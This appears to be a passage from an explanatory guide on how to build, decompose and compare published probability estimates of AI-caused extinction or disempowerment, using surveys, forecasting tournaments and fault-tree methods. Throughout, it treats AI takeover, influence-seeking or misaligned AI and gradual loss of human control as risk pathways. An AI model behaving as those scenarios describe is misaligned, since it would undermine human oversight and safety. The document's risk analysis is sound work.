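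A second model can make the guess matter less. If the analyst is also 80% confident in that model, and the two would fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 4%. Models of AI risk are unlikely to be this independent, because their builders often read the same literature and may share its omissions.

### The AI Safety Camp map

The map by Herrington's team is an example of how people notice omissions. Its tree divides possible futures four times, making five end branches. The first division separates worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely from those where it does not. The AI-driven worlds then divide by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. The single-AI worlds divide by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing. A simple missile-detection system with the authority to retaliate would not have one. Finally, the worlds where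 the AI does have such a model divide by whether it expects the catastrophe.

The online tool's sensitivity analysis calculates the derivative of the total with respect to each number, or how fast the total changes as that number changes. In an earlier example, a user gave single-AI worlds a weight of 60% and a risk of 20%, and worlds with many AIs a weight of 40% and a risk of 10%, for a total of 16%. The derivative for the single-AI risk is 0.60, so raising that risk by 1 point raises the total by 0.6 points. The derivative for the single-AI weight is 0.20 − 0.10, or 0.10, because any weight added to single-AI worlds is taken from worlds with many AIs. Fault-tree analysts call the same idea "Birnbaum's measure", one of the importance measures covered in Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*.

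Before this user thought of worlds with many AIs, the total risk was equal to the single-AI risk of 20%, so its derivative with respect to that risk was 1. This could not show that a second branch was missing, because a derivative can be calculated only for a number already in the formula, and the formula did not include the second branch's weight or risk.

Adding the branch with a weight of zero would help only partly, and the user would have to think of the branch first. The derivative for its risk would be zero, because the risk in a branch with no weight does not affect the total, so the user might conclude that the branch was unimportant. The derivative for its weight would be −0.10, which correctly shows that giving the branch more weight would lower the total.

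Herrington's team found a missing pathway while dividing up the possible worlds for their tree. They realised they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe to happen. This led them to consider powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems that make mistakes, a possibility they had not thought much about and now consider significantly more likely. They compare anyone who finds such mistakes implausible to a chimpanzee who thinks that humans, having reached the moon, could not be foolish enough to cause climate change.

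Readers of the post suggested other factors that the tree left out, including how fast AI will advance, whether current alignment methods will keep working, how seriously governments will take the danger and whether countries will agree to a strong ban. Some readers also thought the tree's branches about what the AI knows or expects had little to do with the risk. The team replied that a structure meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

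The five branches cover every possible world, because each division in the tree is between something and its opposite. The factors that readers named are therefore not missing branches in the strict sense. A user who has thought about a ban can allow for it when choosing the risk for each branch, and the total may be correct. But the sensitivity analysis cannot show how much the ban matters. Suppose the user's 20% risk for single-AI worlds reflects a 30% chance of a ban, with a 6% risk if there is one and 26% if there is not. Each 10-point increase in the chance of a ban would lower the risk in those worlds by 2 points, but the user would not see this because the tree contains only the 20% figure.

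### A tree built around the environment

One participant in the same project thought the usual arguments about AI catastrophe neglected the world in which the harm would happen. An early version of the group's tree had about a dozen entries for the AI's abilities and only two for its environment. The participant started again by asking what makes society vulnerable to a catastrophe and how AI could make it more so. The resulting formula multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them, which the participant calls "lock-in".

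This tree applies equally to a misaligned superintelligence, deliberate misuse and thousands of interacting bots. Because it names no pathways, it doesn't leave any particular one out. However, if someone considers the first two conditions nearly certain, their estimate depends almost entirely on how likely they think lock-in is, and to judge that they still have to imagine how it might happen. Someone who has never thought of gradual disempowerment could overlook it here as easily as in a model that lists pathways.

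The endpoint also differs, because a decline that outpaces efforts to correct it does not necessarily end in extinction. The two approaches may work best together. An analyst who has listed what AI systems might do could then go through society's weaknesses, such as its dependence on electricity or on trusted information, and check whether any listed pathway exploits them.

### Measuring the effect of structure

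Once a model contains several pathways, the analyst can remove one at a time and recalculate the total. In the running example, the total of 11.5% falls to 6.9% without takeover, 7.8% without gradual loss, 9.7% without misuse and 10.6% without war. Each drop measures how much the estimate depends on including that pathway. Actually preventing a pathway might change the risk by a different amount, because a world that avoided takeover, for example, might have more time for a gradual loss of control.

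Removing one pathway at a time can be misleading when pathways overlap. Suppose takeover has a 5% chance, and gradual loss has a 4% chance but happens only in futures where takeover also happens. The total risk is 5%. Removing gradual loss leaves it at 5%, and removing takeover lowers it to 4%. Each pathway seems to matter little, although together they account for all of the risk.

The solution is to add the pathways in every possible order and average each one's contributions. Takeover contributes 5 points when added first and 1 when added second, for an average of 3. Gradual loss contributes 4 points when added first and none when added second, for an average of 2. These averages, which sum to the total of 5, are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method to divide the gains from cooperation. Applied to pathways, the method divides the probability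 of each catastrophic future equally among the pathways that occur in it. This shares the overlap fairly, but it does not show which pathway did more to cause the catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues recommend a related check on a model's inputs. If the inputs rank in the same order by Shapley value when different experts supply the numbers, the model is internally coherent. They caution that it may still be wrong about the world.

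An analyst who is unsure of the model's structure can run several structures on the same inputs. For example, the inputs might be a 40% chance that alignment fails, a 50% chance that oversight fails if alignment does, a 20% chance that a ban on dangerous AI succeeds, and an independent 3% chance that misuse causes a catastrophe. The alignment and oversight figures assume there is no ban, as does the misuse figure if a ban would stop misuse.

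| Structure | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Takeover only | 20% |
| Takeover, with a ban that would prevent it | 16% |
| Takeover and misuse, no ban | 22.4% |
| Takeover and misuse, with a ban that would prevent only takeover | 18.5% |
| Takeover and misuse, with a ban that would prevent both | 17.9% |

The choice of structure changes the total by up to 6.4 percentage points. Raising the chance that oversight fails from 25% to 75% raises the total in the first row from 10% to 30%, so with these inputs, a disagreement of that size about oversight would change the total more than any structural choice in the table. The comparison is valid only if each input means the same thing in every row. If the 40% already allowed for the possibility of a ban, the second row would count the ban twice.

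Jackson and colleagues suggest maintaining several models and averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. If models with different assumptions agree, the analyst can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, he or she can look for the assumption responsible. Two models may also give very different totals but rank safety measures in the same order, which could be enough to decide what to do first.

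Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but nobody can score models of AI extinction this way, so the weights have to come from judgement. The analyst should also average only structures that might be right. Someone who believes misuse could cause a catastrophe has no reason to give weight to the first two rows of the table, which set the probability of such a catastrophe to zero. Either of the last two rows could be right, because the analyst may not know whether a ban would also prevent misuse.

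All of the structures may still omit the same pathway. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. The car experiments suggest that the second team should also write its own list of pathways before it sees the first team's, because people who start from an incomplete list tend to overlook what it leaves out.

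## Comparing published estimates

Most published estimates of AI risk are a single number with a few words of explanation, so readers cannot remove one pathway and recalculate the total. People who quote the number often leave out even the outcome it refers to and the period it covers.

In 2020, Toby Ord published an estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a hundred years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites this figure as AI's contribution to the chance of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower outcome over a shorter period. Yet the paper's own definition of existential risk includes futures in which people survive in a permanently much worse state.

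### Eight figures side by side

The largest set of answers comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the final results, following the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers asked about AI advances in general. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, though the organisers looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found no large effect.

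In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote an account of it, counts 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The AI experts were a small group, so the 95% confidence interval around their median is wide, from 0.49% to 10%.

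These figures and Ord's are now history. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and the same people might answer differently today.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. These are estimates of the risk of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, not of extinction.

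On Metaculus, about 1,700 forecasters put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 1% (jzima, 2017), and 142 put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 2% (will_aldred, 2024). Growiec and Prettner cite a March 2026 Metaculus estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They pass on a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, since nobody will care about lost points after an extinction.

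| Estimate | Endpoint | Horizon | Condition | Pathways counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 (history) | Existential catastrophe | About 100 years | None | Unaligned AI | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 (history) | Extinction | By 2100 | None | All AI routes | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | None | All AI routes | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
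| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | None | AI routes | About 3% |
| jzima's Metaculus question | Extinction | Before 2100 | None | All causes, AI or not | 1% |
| will_aldred's Metaculus question | Extinction | Five years after AGI | AGI arrives | All causes, AI or not | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | AI routes | 2% |
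| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI routes | 10% |

The panel's 2% and 10% estimates come from the same experts and differ only in the assumed speed of AI progress. To get an unconditional figure, a reader would also need to know how likely each speed is.

The choice of endpoint matters about as much. Hadshar reports that the tournament's median estimates for an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts. The medians for extinction were nearly six times lower among superforecasters and four times lower among experts. The 2026 panel's endpoint also excludes any gradual loss of control in which few people die.

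Two of the Metaculus figures seem to conflict, since 5% for extinction or near-extinction is five times the 1% for extinction. But near-extinction here means a fall in population of at least 95%, which could leave about 400 million people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process that devastates the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying gives

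0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011, or 1.1%,

which almost matches the 1%. The match may be partly luck, because only 44 people had answered the question about 400 million. The same step works less well on older Metaculus figures quoted in *Is it so much to ask*, which gives 0.3% for extinction and an implied 12.16% for a fall of more than 95%. Multiplying 12.16% by 22% gives 2.7%, still nine times the 0.3%.

### Converting a single-pathway figure

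Suppose an analyst has published a 5% chance of catastrophe through takeover, and a reader wants to compare it with an all-pathway estimate. If each catastrophe has one main cause, then

all-pathway total = single-pathway estimate / share,

where the share is the chance that this pathway is the cause, given that AI causes a catastrophe. If takeover accounts for 40% of all AI catastrophes, the total is 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, or 12.5%. Critch's figures imply nearly the same share, since loss of control of an early AGI makes up 35 of his 85 percentage points.

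Shares are hard to find. The most direct source is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021. The organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers were to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and give the probability of each of these scenarios:

- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
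- **Influence-seeking AI:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all control.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War:** AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war.
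- **Other scenarios.**

The five named scenarios each had a median estimate between 10% and 12.5% and a mean between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and the highest mean, at 25%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50%.

The right share for converting the 5% depends on which of these scenarios the analyst meant by "takeover".

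| What the 5% covers | Share used | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| All three misaligned-AI scenarios | 50% (median) | 10% |
| Superintelligence and influence-seeking AI | 30% to 36% (means) | 14% to 17% |
| Superintelligence only | 20% (upper quartile) | 25% |
| Superintelligence only | 5% (lower quartile) | 100% |

The last row is absurd because it combines two people's beliefs. A researcher who thinks superintelligence would account for only 5% of AI catastrophes probably also gives that scenario much less than a 5% chance of happening. The analyst who published the 5% estimate probably has a different share in mind. The conversion is sound only with the analyst's own share. Someone else's can be very different, since for every scenario in the survey, at least one researcher gave a share of 70% or more. The researchers were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of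 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Averaging the shares does not solve the problem, because dividing by the average share gives a lower total than averaging the possible totals. If a scenario carries a 5% risk and its true share of the total is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, dividing by the average share of 40% gives a total of 12.5%. But the two possible totals are 25% and 8.3%, which average 16.7%. The survey's six medians also add up to at most 82.5%, so dividing by the median for one scenario will tend to give too high a total.

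The researchers may also have disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The survey's definition included any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One commenter noted that this seems to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The organisers confirmed that they meant to include such cases, but a respondent remembered being unsure about them. Including them lowers takeover's share of AI catastrophes and so raises any total calculated from that share.

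The formula can even give a total above 100%. For example, a takeover estimate of 60% divided by a borrowed share of 50% gives 120%. This is because the conversion assumes that an analyst's estimates for misuse and war rise in proportion to their estimate for takeover. For a high takeover estimate, it is safer to keep that figure and estimate the chance of the other pathways in futures without a takeover. If that chance is 10%, the total is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 64%.

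### What 241 language models agree on

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard deviation among the AI researchers.

Each model also chose the most likely main cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, competitive pressure for 10%, organisational failure for 1%, and malicious use for almost none.

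The 88% is the proportion of answers that ranked loss of control highest, which is not the share that the conversion formula needs. With four causes on the list, a cause can rank highest with barely more than a quarter of the probability. If two models both put the total at 10% and rank loss of control highest, one could assign it just over 2.5% and the other nearly 10%.

| Cause | Model A | Model B |
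|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 9% | 3% |
| Competitive pressure | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Organisational failure | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Malicious use | 0.2% | 2% |
| Total | 10% | 10% |

Models A and B would both answer "10%, loss of control". But if researchers could prevent every loss of control, model A's total would fall to 1% and model B's only to 7%. Kauk's results cannot distinguish between these two models, so they show close agreement on the total and the top-ranked cause but little about how much risk the models assign to each pathway.

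The list of causes had no "other" entry, although "other scenarios" had the highest median among the researchers surveyed in 2020. The list also put companies and armies handing control to AI in the category of competitive pressure. Concern about gradual disempowerment might therefore have led a model to select that category, or to select loss of control because the outcome is the same.

Even the agreement on the total is weaker evidence than 241 separate opinions would be. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by how developers trained the models. Newer models agreed with one another more closely, which could be because they assess the risk better or because they share more training data. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, with a typical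 model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest.

Forecasters can also agree on AI's share of the total risk but disagree about the total. Ord puts the risk from all causes at about 17%, and AI makes up 60% of it. AI also makes up 60% of the Metaculus figure for extinction or near-extinction, which is about 5%. The median expert on the 2026 panel put AI's share at 67% if AI progress is rapid, out of a total of about 15%.

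### Similar totals from different parts

Growiec and Prettner show how different beliefs can lie behind similar totals. Their model concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and has four probabilities:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives.
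- *p*₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start, if it takes over.
- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change.

Catastrophe can come from an AI that is misaligned from the start or from one whose goals go wrong later, so

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The values are illustrations chosen to reproduce the published totals of well-known people, who did not supply the values themselves. Three of the resulting cases have totals between 15% and 20%.

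| Their name for the case | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Misaligned from the start | Goes wrong later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15.2% |

The first two totals differ by less than one percentage point but depend on different assumptions. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow, the agnostic's total would double to 37.5%, while the "Loving Grace" total would stay at 19.5% because it is already conditional on such AI arriving. Leaving out AI that goes wrong later would cut the agnostic's total by a third and the "Loving Grace" total by more than half.

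Growiec and Prettner's model covers only takeover. They say that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk, but some of the estimates they reproduce may already include these. For instance, they match "Machines of Loving Grace" to Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. If part of that estimate is for misuse, a takeover model that reproduces all of it has at least one probability that is too high. Similarly, their superforecaster case reproduces the tournament's 0.38% estimate of extinction risk with a formula that also counts disempowerment.

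### How much of the spread comes from pathways

At low probabilities, pathways hardly overlap, so leaving some out lowers the estimate in proportion to the risk they carry. Leaving out half the risk halves the estimate, but an analyst would have to leave out 99.9% of it to report 0.01% instead of 10%. Omitted pathways can easily explain why one person says 5% and another 12%, but they cannot alone explain gaps of several orders of magnitude.

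Forecasts in the 2022 tournament differed by much more than a factor of ten. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks and excludes those of exactly zero. The 5th percentile is about one in 80 million a year and the 95th is 0.593%. Over the whole period to 2100, these amount to roughly one in a million and 37%, which differ by a factor of about 400,000. All the forecasters estimated the risk of the same outcome over the same period, with no AI pathway excluded. A pessimist and an optimist may still have imagined different pathways, but for that to explain the gap, the optimist would have had to overlook nearly all of the risk the pessimist saw.

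The three versions of the 2023 survey's extinction question give another way to measure this. Their means differed by at most 5 percentage points, while the standard deviation within each version was between 22 and 26 points. The variance between the versions is about 3.2 squared percentage points, compared with about 557 within them, so

share of variance explained by wording = 3.2 / (3.2 + 557) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

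More than 99% of the variance was therefore among people who had read the same wording. This test covers only the question's stated scope. Some respondents may have thought only of takeover when asked about all AI advances, and that would count as variation within a version.

Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chooses to attend such an event and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

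Pathways matter more when they combine with other differences in scope. Suppose one estimate is 0.4% and another is 20%, a factor of 50. Covering half as many pathways could account for a factor of 2. Counting only extinction, instead of any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, could account for a factor of 5, judging by the tournament. Assuming slow instead of rapid AI progress could account for another factor of 5, judging by the 2026 panel. Multiplied together, these factors explain the whole gap, so the two analysts might not disagree about AI. The factors would probably not be independent in practice, but the example shows why readers should check the endpoint and condition as well as the list of pathways.

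When two people have given probabilities for each pathway, a reader can work out how much of the gap between their totals comes from the pathways they include and how much from the probabilities they assign. The online tool Herrington presents has a "crux analysis" that replaces one person's number with the other's and shows how much the total changes. The same method works for a missing pathway. Suppose Ana counts only takeover, at 4%, while Ben gives takeover 10% and other pathways a further 6%, for a total of 16%. If Ana adds Ben's other pathways, her total rises to 10%. If she instead keeps her own list and adopts his number for takeover, her total also rises to 10%. The difference in pathways and the disagreement about takeover therefore each explain half of the 12-point gap.

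### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute also studied disagreement directly, by bringing together 22 people with opposing views. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Both groups estimated the same outcome, so a difference in the stated endpoint cannot explain the gap.

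That outcome was extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning at least a million years with either a tiny world economy or fewer than a million people. A takeover that left a few million people alive in a booming machine economy would not count. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, a much smaller ratio.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, and neither group moved far towards the other during the study. Their estimates were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which counted large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

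The sceptics therefore also thought AI could be harmful, and much of the disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be. Changing the endpoint and horizon reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to 1.3, a far larger effect than the choice of pathways is likely to have. The original disagreement was still real, because the two groups expected very different things this century. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is.

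Growiec and Prettner summarise a 2025 survey by Severin Field, who found that experts disagree partly because some know the main arguments about AI safety much better than others. Field also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low P(doom), and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. The 2023 survey fits the first finding, since researchers who had thought a lot about the extinction question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. People who are already worried may be more likely to study the arguments, so neither result shows that learning them makes people worry.

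Field's two camps disagree mainly about takeover. Someone who sees AI as a tool has good reason to think takeover is unlikely, but terrorists can still use a tool to make a pathogen, and armies can use one to start a war. If that person's P(doom) is close to zero, either they think these other dangers are very unlikely to cause the catastrophe or they have not counted them. Asking them for a separate estimate of the risk from misuse would show which explanation is right.

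Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the forecasts of the institute's expert panel came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Averaging estimates with different scopes

Averaging probabilities makes sense if they are all for the same event. The average of a 5% takeover estimate and an 11.5% all-pathway estimate is 8.25%, which is neither the chance of takeover nor the chance of an AI catastrophe. The average also depends on which estimate people choose to report, even when their beliefs are identical. If ten analysts hold exactly the beliefs in the running example, the average is 5.65% when nine report takeover only and one reports all pathways, but 10.85% when one reports takeover only and nine report all pathways.

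Lists of famous people's estimates have this problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives five: 46% for Paul Christiano, 50% for Holden Karnofsky, over 80% for Dan Hendrycks, over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Counting "over 80%" as 80% and "over 95%" as 95% gives a mean of about 74%. But according to the paper, many experts give no timeframe and they define "doom" differently, so it is impossible to say which event the 74% refers to. If the language models' 10% is an average of what people have written, it may have the same problem.

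Before averaging, a reader should convert every figure to the same endpoint, horizon, condition and pathways, and leave out any that would take too much guesswork to convert. The same applies before taking a median, which limits the influence of extreme answers but cannot make answers about different events comparable.

### What an estimate should report

Anyone publishing an estimate can save readers most of this work by stating:

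- the endpoint, the horizon and the date of the estimate;
- any condition, such as the arrival of AGI, and how likely it is;
- the probability of each pathway, and how the pathways overlap;
- the probability left for pathways not on the list;
- whether the figures allow for bans, safety research and other catastrophes that might come first.

For the running example, the analyst could write: "As of December 2026, my overall estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 is 11.5%. I make no assumption about when AGI arrives. The estimate combines 5% for takeover, 2% for misuse, 1% for a war that AI sets off and 4% for gradual loss of control, which I treat as independent. Each figure allows for safety research, possible bans and other catastrophes. I have included nothing for pathways I have not thought of." A reader who doubts that gradual loss of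 control is a separate danger could remove it and get 7.8%, and a reader who thinks that unknown pathways carry a further 3% could add that.
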